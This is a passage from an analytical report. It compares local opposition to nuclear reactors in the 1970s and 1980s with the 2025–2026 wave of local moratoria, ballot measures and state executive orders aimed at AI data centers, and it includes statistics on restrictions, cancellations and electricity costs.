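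The commission did not appeal. It rewrote its rules and issued almost no full-power licenses for about a year and a half while its staff prepared the new studies. The Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975 and is still running. No freeway lawsuit affected the whole highway program as quickly, because no single agency licensed all roads.

### Wyhl and Seabrook

Protest at Wyhl, a village in the wine country of southwestern Germany, stopped a plant altogether. The state had first planned to build the reactor at nearby Breisach but chose Wyhl after people in Breisach objected. On February 18, 1975, local farmers, winegrowers and their supporters occupied the Wyhl site. Police cleared it two days later, but at the end of that week a crowd of about 28,000 gathered and people took the site back. They held it for most of the year. A court in Freiburg withdrew the building permit in 1977 because the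 design did not protect against a rupture of the reactor vessel. A higher court reversed that decision in 1982, so the utility could legally have built the plant. The following year the state's premier announced that the region would not need the electricity for another decade, and nobody built the plant.

Protesters did not stop construction of the nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, but they contributed to the financial collapse of the utility building it. In the spring of 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people at the site after an occupation organized by a coalition called the Clamshell Alliance. Electricity customers did more damage by objecting to paying for a plant that was not yet producing power. In 1978 voters removed a governor who supported that charge, and in 1979 the state banned it. The utility then had to borrow more, canceled the second of its two planned reactors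 in 1984 and went bankrupt in 1988.

Opponents also found an unusual way to try to block the Seabrook plant, through evacuation planning. Federal rules required an evacuation plan before a reactor could operate at full power. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to take part in planning for Massachusetts towns near the plant, which lies close to the state border. The NRC then changed its rules to accept a plan written by the utility, and licensed Seabrook in 1990. The first reactor had cost more than $6 billion, while the original estimate for both planned reactors was under $1 billion.

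### Why similar movements had different results

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He examined how easily outsiders in each country could influence policy through parties, legislatures and agencies, and how well each government could carry out its policies.

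Sweden's political system was open and its government effective. Opponents worked through political parties, and after a 1980 referendum the parliament decided to build no reactors beyond the twelve already planned. The American system was also open, but power was so divided that opponents could block plants more easily than they could change national policy. West Germany's system was fairly closed, which pushed opponents toward occupying construction sites, but its states and courts could still delay construction. France's system was closed and its government effective. The government kept building through large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died.

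Kitschelt's explanation accounts well for the forms that protest took, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of how many reactors each country built. All four countries faced higher oil prices and slower growth in demand after 1973, but they financed reactors differently. A state-owned French utility borrowed with government backing and built many reactors to a few standard designs. Dozens of American utilities, many of them privately owned, ordered custom plants and had to satisfy lenders and state rate commissions.

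### How much of the halt came from protest

American utilities ordered a record of about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. They ordered none between 1978 and the late 2000s, and they canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The timing is evidence against protest as the main cause, because orders peaked after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and collapsed before the Seabrook arrests and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

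Slowing demand for electricity fits the timing better. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades and hardly grew at all in 1974. Over the next ten years it grew by less than 3% a year, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. A 1983 Energy Information Administration review of about 100 canceled reactors found that slower demand growth and trouble raising money were the main reasons. Utilities also canceled many coal plants in the same period, although coal had fewer organized opponents.

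Construction costs were also rising before protest became widespread. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found steep increases among American reactors begun in the late 1960s and early 1970s, even excluding interest. Larger and less familiar designs, poor management and new safety rules all contributed. Opponents had pressed for some of those rules, so protest indirectly caused part of the increase.

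Delay and interest rates made each other worse. Suppose a utility spends money evenly over T years and borrows it at an interest rate r. When the plant opens, the utility has spent or owes this multiple of the construction bill:

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

| | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 8% interest | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| 12% interest | 1.46 | 2.24 |

At an interest rate of 8%, doubling a nuclear plant's construction time adds 40% of the construction bill to its total cost. At 12%, it adds 78%. Opponents who delayed a plant in 1980 therefore did far more financial damage than they could have done in 1965. Nobody can divide the extra cost neatly between protest and interest rates, because part of it came from their combined effect.

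On this evidence, falling demand growth and rising costs explain most of the halt in American reactor orders. Protest explains more about particular plants already under construction. Protest probably mattered more in West Germany, where antinuclear activists helped found the Green Party in 1980. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and a 2002 law set an end date for nuclear power. A later government postponed that date, then brought it forward again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

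### The return of nuclear power in 2025 and 2026

Many governments have since reversed course. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. He also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. That same month Belgium repealed its law on phasing out nuclear power, and in June the World Bank dropped its long-standing refusal to finance reactors. In January 2026 Illinois lifted its remaining ban on new large reactors.

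Demand for electricity is growing again, partly because of data centers. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its owner closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money and now plans to restart it.

Local consent still matters in some places. The operator of Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant restarted a reactor in January 2026, after the governor of the surrounding prefecture agreed. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. A referendum on restarting it failed that August because too few people voted, although most who did were in favor.

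### When local opposition reaches a whole technology

The two cases suggest five conditions under which local opposition can affect a whole technology, not only the places where people object.

| Condition | Cars and freeways | Nuclear power in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The technology depends on few sites | No: drivers could use millions of miles of other roads | Yes: all the reactors stood on fewer than 100 sites |
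| Delay is expensive for the builder | Partly: costs rose, but Washington paid 90% and the state did not depend on revenue from the road | Yes: interest accumulated and the plant earned nothing until it opened |
| Users have a good substitute | Rarely: most suburbs had little transit | Yes: coal and gas plants produced the same electricity |
| Demand is weak | No: driving grew by 3% to 4% a year | Yes, after 1973 |
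| One body licenses every site | No: state highway departments built the roads, and cars needed no permission for a particular route | Yes: the Atomic Energy Commission, then the NRC |

Opponents have power over a builder when there are few possible sites and delay is expensive. Whether anyone else fights hard to keep the project depends on how strong demand is and whether there are good substitutes. When the state's premier gave up on the planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, the region still had enough electricity. A governor who canceled a freeway had to answer to commuters, and it helped to be able to offer them a rail line or another road.

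A single licensing body is useful to opponents only if they can influence it or take it to court. The Calvert Cliffs ruling applied to every American reactor because one commission had made the faulty rules. Central control also let the NRC get around Massachusetts's opposition to the Seabrook plant by changing a rule. In France, a strong central government made local refusal less effective.

Two technologies are too few to show which of these conditions are necessary, especially since all or nearly all five point the same way in each case. Germany also shows that a movement can succeed after some of the conditions no longer hold. Its last reactors closed in 2023 because national law required it, almost half a century after the occupation at Wyhl. The country had just been through an energy crisis, and the reactors' electricity was valuable.

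## How data center projects are stopped, and how often

Data centers, unlike reactors, need no national license. To stop one, opponents have to find a decision the project still needs from a local government, a utility or a court.

### From site selection to construction

Most large projects go through the stages below, although the order varies and some never need a rezoning.

| Stage | Who decides | What residents can do |
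|---|---|---|
| Site selection | The developer, often in confidential talks with officials | Very little, unless a records request or a reporter reveals the plan |
| Announcement | The developer | Organize and ask for a moratorium |
| Rezoning or special exception | A council, county board or zoning board | Testify, or petition for a referendum |
| Utility and tax agreements | A utility, a state commission or a council | Object to rates, tax breaks or sales of public land |
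| Building permits | City or county staff | Very little if the plans meet the code |
| Construction | Courts, if someone sues | Ask a judge to suspend the work |

A developer would lose least if opposition came early, before it had spent much, but residents rarely know about a project then. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) reports that state, county, city and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, knew about a planned data center campus for a year before the public did. Internal emails confirmed this after an environmental group made a public records request. Documents showing the project's full extent came out only days before a rezoning vote. In Bessemer, Alabama, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with developers, and residents sued the city over what they said was inadequate notice of a rezoning (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026).

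Local newspapers and broadcasters give some warning. Miklian looked for coverage in 191 counties where a first project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. By the month a project entered his records, journalists had reported on it in 60% of the counties with at least three local outlets and in 40% of those with fewer. In 15 counties the coverage gave the date of a coming hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead. Counties with early coverage were not noticeably more likely to adopt a restriction. In the five months after the month of the announcement, 11 of 82 counties with coverage and 10 of 82 without it adopted one.

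The rezoning vote is usually the best chance to stop a project, because elected officials have wide discretion to refuse and answer to voters. In Matthews, North Carolina, a proposed data center would have funded half the city's budget. Mayor John Higdon said that messages from residents ran "999 to one against", and the developers withdrew the project from the agenda after he told them the council would reject it unanimously. Levy reports that an organizer in Indiana counted more than a dozen projects there that had lost rezoning petitions.

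But a project needs no rezoning if the local code already allows it on the site, and many codes don't mention data centers. Rogers and colleagues found that local governments in Georgia classify them as light industry, heavy industry, utilities, warehouses or special uses. The classification can determine whether there is a public vote.

Residents who lose a council vote can sometimes force a referendum, but the attempt often fails on procedure. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, recorded several such failures by April 2026 on its page *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Organizers in Joplin, Missouri, collected 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the tax incentives for a data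 center were not open to a referendum. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a data center ordinance that petitioners thought too weak, which avoided a public vote and left the council free to pass another ordinance.

Agreements about power and taxes can come before or after the zoning decision. Maxx Kossof, an executive at a Chicago development firm, told Levy that a company could have power for a site and still fail to get the zoning. Some developers were therefore thinking of selling their sites as soon as they had secured electricity. In Waterloo, Iowa, opposition began when residents learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, and they pressed for a pause.

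Once a data center has its permits, opponents mostly have to go to court to stop it. The city of Pine Island, Minnesota, had already issued a permit for a data center, with construction due to start in July 2026, when an environmental group won a temporary order blocking the work. Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* reports that the group argued the city's review was unclear about the project's scope and had not studied its environmental effects. That case rested on Minnesota law, but a large project near Boulder City, Nevada, was subject to federal review because it was planned for public land. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that a federal administrative court suspended the project's authorization after concluding that the government had probably erred by approving it without a proper environmental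 analysis. Both orders were temporary, and both concerned the quality of a study, which an agency can usually redo.

### Birmingham

Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a moratorium and then permanent rules within a few months, but the project that had alarmed residents still went ahead. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that runs computing centers for AI and whose customers include Microsoft and Meta, planned a 300-megawatt data center in a corporate park in the Oxmoor Valley, near homes and schools. BirminghamWatch's *Battle Against Oxmoor Valley Data Center Fizzles but Residents Left With Concerns* (2026) reports that the data center was expected to use about twice as much electricity as all the city's households.

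A Nebius affiliate started buying the land on October 1, 2025, before the company had announced its plans, and eventually paid about $90 million for it. The city's planning director, Katrina Thomas, later testified that her office heard of the proposal from the city's economic development director in early October and met with Nebius in November and December. Those meetings worried her, so she asked the city's lawyers to consider a moratorium, according to WBHM's *Court hearing in case challenging Birmingham data center to resume next month* (2026).

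Birmingham announced on December 16 that it was considering a pause on new data centers. On January 7 it issued the first permit for the Nebius site. The council postponed its vote on January 13 and asked the zoning board to study the idea. The board recommended a six-month pause on January 27, a day after Nebius applied to build. On March 3 the council adopted a 180-day pause on new applications for facilities of 20 megawatts or more. It exempted two projects already in the permitting process, Nebius's and an expansion by another company, DC BLOX. In April, while the pause was in force, the city issued permits for the first phases of Nebius's construction, according to The Bama Buzz's *$40 million in new building permits for Birmingham data center*.

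The council never voted on whether the data center belonged in the Oxmoor Valley. Birmingham's zoning code did not mention data centers and let the planning director assign an unlisted use to the most similar category. Thomas chose the category the site was already zoned for. She testified that the city had treated other data centers in the valley the same way, so refusing a permit "would be arbitrary on our part".

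The only public votes on the project were on Nebius's requests to the zoning board for special exceptions for a substation and a switching station. More than 100 residents came to the board's meeting on March 26, and neighbors objected for nearly five hours. Board members left believing they had approved the substation and refused the switching station. Two weeks later the city attorney advised that both requests had failed, because each needed four of the five votes. She added that neither facility met the code's definition of a "utility substation", so Nebius had never needed the board's permission.

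Mayor Randall Woodfin said the city could not apply the pause to Nebius retroactively. He said it had lost two similar lawsuits, and a third loss could bring punitive damages without stopping the project. Some residents think the city had more choice. In one of at least three lawsuits, Rob and Gail Sansome, who live about 800 feet from the site, argue that the city broke its own zoning code when it issued the permits. On July 10 a county judge let their case proceed to a hearing on whether to suspend construction. The hearing took two days that month and was due to resume on August 12.

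In June the Birmingham council passed permanent rules by a vote of 6–3. Alabama Political Reporter's *Birmingham approves data center ordinance, facing public's criticism* (2026) describes 20 requirements for hyperscale data centers, which the city defines as those larger than 200,000 square feet or needing more than 30 megawatts. These data centers must recirculate their cooling water, stand at least 500 feet from residential zones, and commission noise studies before and after construction. City staff told the public that Birmingham could not ban data centers outright, because it had to allow any legal land use somewhere.

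An April draft required every hyperscale project to get a special exception, which meant a public hearing. The final version dropped this requirement, and more than 50 speakers asked the council to change the ordinance, many of them to restore the hearing. Supporters of an immediate vote answered that the exempt projects could expand without any rules while the council waited. The new rules require developers to write to property owners within 500 feet. But WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026) found that the rules don't explain how the city will check whether a data center still complies once it is running.

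Opponents in Birmingham won limits on water, noise and location that last until a council repeals them. The residents of the Oxmoor Valley got none of these protections. The Sansomes' lawyer pointed out that the June rules would not have allowed a hyperscale data center on the Nebius site.

Exemptions like Birmingham's are common. In June 2026, Charlotte, North Carolina, paused new applications for 150 days but let developers continue if they had already submitted a complete application, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Courts have disagreed when governments tried to stop developers that were further along. A judge in Chatham County, North Carolina, exempted a developer that had spent $11 million on its plans from a one-year ban (Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*), while a federal court largely dismissed DC BLOX's case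 against Nashville's moratorium (Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). Hill County, Texas, repealed its pause after a federal lawsuit (K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, 2026).

### What officials and residents say in meetings

In Birmingham, speakers at the hearing overwhelmingly wanted stricter rules than the council passed. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, found a similar divide across the country. They collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and identified 1,707 that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that mentioned data centers rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by the spring of 2026, while mentions of casinos and drug treatment clinics stayed about level.

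They then divided the relevant passages into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences. They coded 128 of these by hand for topic, speaker and tone, and used a language model to code the rest. They measured tone by subtracting the percentage of negative comments from the percentage of positive ones. Meetings where only officials discussed data centers scored nearly +25. Meetings where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking scored about −60. Speakers were most positive about jobs and economic development, and most negative about air quality and noise.

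The language model matched the hand coding on tone in only 76% of the test blocks, but nearly all the errors involved neutral passages, and it coded just 3 of the 50 negative blocks as positive. A bigger problem is that the two kinds of meeting may have dealt with different projects. An unpopular proposal draws more residents and may also make officials more critical, so the two groups probably disagree less about the same building than the gap between 25 and −60 suggests. The residents who come to meetings are also not a random sample.

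### Where and when governments restricted data centers

Miklian matched the 603 local restrictions in his count with 2,191 proposed data center projects. He took the restrictions from Moratorium Nation, a public dataset by Michael Bommarito, and compiled the projects from two project trackers, federal air permit records and the research group Epoch AI. The restrictions cover about one in seven US counties, and 534 of them date from 2026. By October, 502 were still active and local governments had extended another 46. Governments had repealed only six, 19 had expired, and new rules had replaced 30.

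These totals are provisional. The systematic search for restrictions ran only from May to July 2026, so the list probably misses some later ones. Its compilers also marked 234 of the 603 records to be checked against the original source.

More than half of the counties that adopted a restriction, 256 of 445, had no recorded project. For example, Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbors, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Still, about 27% of counties with a recorded project adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one.

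Counties that responded to a project tended to act early. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. In the month a project was announced and the five months after it, a county's monthly chance of doing so was 1.76 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. In the following six months it was only 0.38 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

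Restrictions may also spread through opposition groups that work in several counties. Counties that shared an opposition group, but no border, with a county that had acted in the previous three months adopted their own first restriction in 14 of 202 monthly observations, far above the usual rate. After Miklian accounted for state, month and other differences, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Groups may also choose to work in counties that were already likely to act.

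### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Miklian tested whether local restrictions prevent data centers from being built, using the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. He called a project "exposed" if a government in its county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. He then checked which projects had started construction by October 2026.

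| Group | Projects | Started | Share started | Adjusted difference from other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 | 16% | −7.9 points |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 | 24% | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 | 3% | −20.2 points |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 | 47% | |

The unadjusted gap between 16% and 47% looks like strong evidence that restrictions work. But 86 of the 110 exposed projects dated from 2026, so they had at most ten months to break ground, and many of the others had years. Miklian's regression corrects for this:

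started = b × (early restriction) + (effect of announcement month) + c × log(1 + megawatts) + d × (size unknown)

Here "started" is 1 if construction had begun and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of interest. The regression has a term for each announcement month, so it compares a project announced in March 2026 with others announced that month. This shrinks the gap from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are consistent with a considerable effect and with none. Only 15 exposed projects had a full year of follow-up, and the range will narrow with more time.

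By October, 24 of the 110 exposed projects (22%) had been canceled, compared with about 9% of the other 788. However, the restriction came first in only eight of the 24 cases. In ten, the developer had already canceled, and in the other six both happened in the same month. If only the eight clear cases count, the rate is about 7%, no higher than elsewhere. Some councils probably passed a moratorium to keep a defeated project from coming back, and some projects probably failed for financial reasons unrelated to the council.

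The gap was largest where Miklian's sources showed no earlier opposition, although he had expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organized. Only one of the 39 projects without earlier opposition had started, and the 18.8-point difference between the two exposed groups is clearly larger than chance would explain. He suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to organize against, but also puts the project beyond the reach of a moratorium on new applications. If so, recorded opposition is partly a sign that a project is well advanced. Birmingham's Nebius project fits this account closely.

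The 39 projects may also have been weaker from the start, since a speculative proposal with no customer might attract neither protesters nor builders. Some may have met opposition that went unrecorded, such as residents' calls to a commissioner. Miklian relied on four databases of protests and campaigns, which cover some places better than others, and he found that local media were scarcer in these counties.

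Matching projects to restrictions by county also makes the results less reliable. A city's moratorium does not bind projects outside the city limits, but the analysis treats every project in the county as exposed. It even includes Nebius's data center in Independence, Missouri, which that city's moratorium expressly exempts. Excluding that project raises the estimated gap to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. The starting month is also unknown for 15 of the 18 exposed projects that started, so those 15 may have broken ground before the restriction.

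Miklian concludes that residents are more likely to succeed if they act within six months. His data support this for getting a restriction passed but don't establish it for stopping construction. His main comparison is between projects restricted early and all other projects, most of which faced no restriction, so it doesn't show whether early restrictions stop construction more often than late ones.

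### The votes of November 2026

Voters were much less divided than councils. Miklian identified 42 local ballot questions about data centers on November 3, 2026, in 39 places in eight states. The restrictive side won all of them, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. On the 32 binding questions, voters approved 26 bans, moratoria or conditions on developers and rejected six measures that would have allowed or assisted development. Four of those six were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio.

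Miklian could match 38 of these places to their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had voted for Donald Trump. The data center votes had similar results in places that Trump won and places that Kamala Harris won. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump got 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% of voters took the restrictive side, compared with 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, which Harris won.

Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026 includes at least 50 local measures in 13 states, 41 of them scheduled for the general election (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Voters had decided 47 by November 4, and 46 of those results favored tighter controls. The two counts overlap heavily, so adding them would count many measures twice.

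Ballotpedia's and Miklian's tallies also differ slightly. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026), which republishes an election-night report by the news service Stateline, mentions one North Dakota measure that data center supporters won. That is consistent with Ballotpedia's 46 of 47 but not with opponents winning every measure, so Miklian's list probably omits this one.

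The margins are so large that a missing question or two hardly matters. The choice of places matters more, because a data center question usually reached the ballot after opponents had collected signatures or when a council was under pressure, so opposition was already strong in these places. Still, almost no local cause wins every time it reaches a ballot. The binding bans will last until someone repeals them, while the ten advisory results leave the decision with the same officials as before.

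Some councils acted within days of the election. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centers on November 10, although it had no applications for one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing pause to June 30, 2027.

### Counts of blocked and canceled projects

No public agency counts the projects that opponents stop, so the usual figures come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, and Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate. Levy reports that Data Center Watch found 20 proposals worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed from April to June 2025, two-thirds of the projects it was tracking. Press coverage of its report on the same months of 2026 gave a figure of $68 billion. Heatmap counts only cancellations. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) cites Heatmap's total of 20 for the first quarter of 2026,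 twice the previous record, set the quarter before.

| Compiled by | Period | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | 20 projects, $98 billion | Proposals blocked or delayed amid local or state opposition |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | $68 billion | "Disrupted" projects |
| Heatmap News | January–March 2026 | 20 projects | Cancellations after local opposition |
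| Miklian | Up to October 2026 | 95 of 898 projects | Cancellations for any reason |

The dollar figures are the least reliable. They add up what developers said they would spend, and they count a delayed project in full even if construction starts a few months later. The total fell from $98 billion to $68 billion in a year when local restrictions multiplied, so it may depend mainly on whether a few giant projects happen to be in dispute. Data Center Watch also sells its full reports as a guide to political risk, which gives it some interest in a high number.

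If Heatmap is right that no quarter before 2026 had more than about ten cancellations, at least half of the 20 projects that Data Center Watch counted in the spring of 2025 (the first row of the table) were probably delayed rather than cancelled.

A record of only canceled projects also can't show how many similar campaigns failed, or whether the developer went on to build in another county. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a report for the consultancy Carbon Direct, has this limitation because it draws lessons from canceled projects in Arizona, Georgia, Indiana, Missouri and elsewhere. Histories of the freeway revolts have the same limitation.

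Cancellations are still few relative to the number of data centers under development. BirminghamWatch cites a Pew Research Center figure of more than 1,500 planned data centers, and Reason cites 2,788 from the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group. Cancellations in Heatmap's record quarter amounted to about 1% of either total. If that pace continued for a year, they would reach between 3% and 5%.

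Developers take the risk more seriously than those percentages suggest. A broker at the real estate company JLL told Levy that opponents had organized against seven or eight of his recent deals. In a securities filing in October 2025, Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among the things that could delay its construction projects.

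## How local refusals become state and federal rules, or are overridden

A county moratorium applies only in that county and usually expires. The freeway revolts had wider effects because Congress wrote some of the protesters' demands into federal law. San Francisco's supervisors rejected most of the city's freeways in 1959, but Congress did not protect parks from highways until 1966. Data center opponents got a response from state governments much sooner, in the summer of 2026. But governors took the most prominent measures alone, by executive order, and a later governor can cancel such an order.

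State legislatures have been slower than local governments to restrict data centers. In July, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced bills to pause data center construction. Only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor, and neither governor signed. Cities and counties went ahead anyway. Aton (2026) pointed out in *Coming to a county near you* that companies find this harder to deal with because they have to lobby hundreds of local governments. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that local governments in California had passed or proposed between June and late October.

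### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state to pause large data centers. The state's environmental department must hold every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a data center that can use 50 megawatts or more. A permit is discretionary if officials can refuse it or attach conditions. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a whole class of projects instead of a single one.

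Hochul expects the study to take about a year, so people often call this a one-year pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the order sets no deadline. A slow study would prolong the pause, and the governor's own agencies control its pace.

The order also leaves several ways to keep building. Applications the department accepted as complete before July 14 can proceed, as can projects that need only local permits. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) suggests that clients consider redesigning a project to stay below 50 megawatts. Splitting a campus into smaller buildings would not avoid the threshold, because the order counts facilities on adjoining land as one data center.

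The study descends from the review requirements of the freeway era. In 1975 New York passed its own version of the National Environmental Policy Act, which is stronger than the federal law because it requires state agencies to avoid or reduce environmental harm where practicable. The Department of Public Service must hold a public hearing and examine electricity demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Under the state's rules, a later project that stays within the conditions of a generic study may not need a full review of its own. The study could therefore set stricter terms for data centers and shorten the process for companies that accept those terms.

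Hochul issued the order instead of signing a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the legislature had passed on June 4. The bill would pause state permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* lists other provisions, including environmental impact assessments, new rate classes for electricity and water, and labor protections. The bill would also require a public hearing before any future permit, according to Foley & Lardner. Some of its requirements would affect existing data centers, according to the trade publication Facilities Dive. New York has more than 130 of them.

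A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act while negotiations continued. On December 2 the bill had not yet reached her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), a report from a rally for the bill. If Hochul signs it, the pause will end after a year, but the rate classes and hearings will stay in the law.

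### Pennsylvania's conditions

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania asked his legislature to attach environmental and transparency standards to the state's tax break for data centers. The legislature did not pass the change, so he made it by executive order on August 18. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts and gives developers two ways to get state permits.

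If a developer signs a consent order, a legal agreement with the state's environmental department, promising to meet Shapiro's GRID standards, the department issues each permit as soon as it is ready. A developer that refuses gets no permits until it has submitted every application. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026) concludes that for such a developer the executive order can work like a moratorium, although Shapiro did not impose one.

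The GRID standards require developers to build, buy or otherwise bring online the electric capacity they need. A rising share, from 10% at the start to 32% by 2035, must come from clean sources in the state that can supply power on demand. Developers must also hold public meetings, invest at least $250 million, create at least 50 well-paid permanent jobs, and limit their emissions and use of water and energy.

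The most useful change for residents may be that developers must now show the state their local approvals before they can get state permits, so a township that refuses a rezoning also stops those permits. Meyer (2026), in *What Shapiro's new data center order does*, explains that developers could previously get state permits and start moving earth before they had local zoning approval. David Sanko, who runs the state association of township supervisors, said that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun.

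The order also makes the process less secret. State agencies under the governor can no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data centers, and the environmental department must publish a map of the proposals it knows about. Data centers already operating must file a yearly report that names their parent company and gives their energy and water use. Agreements that state agencies have already signed remain in force, as do existing permits and tax exemptions.

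The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A Pennsylvania resident who thinks the department issued a permit too early would need some other law to sue under. The Memphis group that saved Overton Park relied on Section 4(f).

Shapiro's order stays in force until he or a later governor amends or rescinds it, but some of its effects would probably outlast it. Developers that sign consent orders will have the standards in their agreements and permits, although a friendlier administration could agree to loosen them. A state statute requires the yearly reports, and the order mainly tells the department to remind data centers of that duty, so only the legislature could remove it. The conditions on the tax break are less secure because a developer could argue in court that a governor cannot add conditions to an exemption that the legislature created. Shapiro said he was "without question"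 within his authority.

Other governors, including those of Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas, have acted, according to *Pennsylvania's Data Center Executive Order Ties Compliance With State's GRID Requirements* (McClure, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

### Who pays for the electricity

When a utility builds a substation or power line for a new customer, it usually recovers much of the cost through the rates all its customers pay. A large data center can need hundreds of millions of dollars of new equipment. If its operator uses less power than planned, or leaves, the other customers keep paying for the equipment.

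Data centers can also raise the price of existing supply. PJM, which runs the electric grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in later years. Pennsylvania's order cites PJM's independent market monitor, who attributed $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy new power generation and to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use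 them.

Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reported that the pledge contained no specific new policies and left most of the work to state and local regulators. Companies can ignore the pledge without breaking the law. Its terms protect other customers only where a utility writes them into a contract or a state commission writes them into a rate schedule. Ohio adopted such a rate schedule in 2025 for the utility AEP Ohio. It requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

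Congress has considered the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, which would amend a 1978 law on utility regulation. Regulators in every state would have to consider a standard requiring data centers of 100 megawatts or more to pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them, and to provide financial guarantees in advance. Regulators would have one year to begin considering it and two years to decide.

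State regulators could decide against the standard in the Ratepayer Protection Act. Representative Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor, told Broadband Breakfast, a news site on internet policy, that it "does not impose a federal mandate". The Constitution prevents Congress from ordering state regulators to carry out a federal policy, but in 1982 the Supreme Court held that Congress could make them consider one. States that have already considered a comparable standard would not have to do anything more. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026) quotes a supporter who says that many states already have special rates for very large customers.

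The committee approved the bill 52–0 in July. The House passed it 417–3 on September 16, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. On September 30 a Senate vote to take it up failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 needed. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

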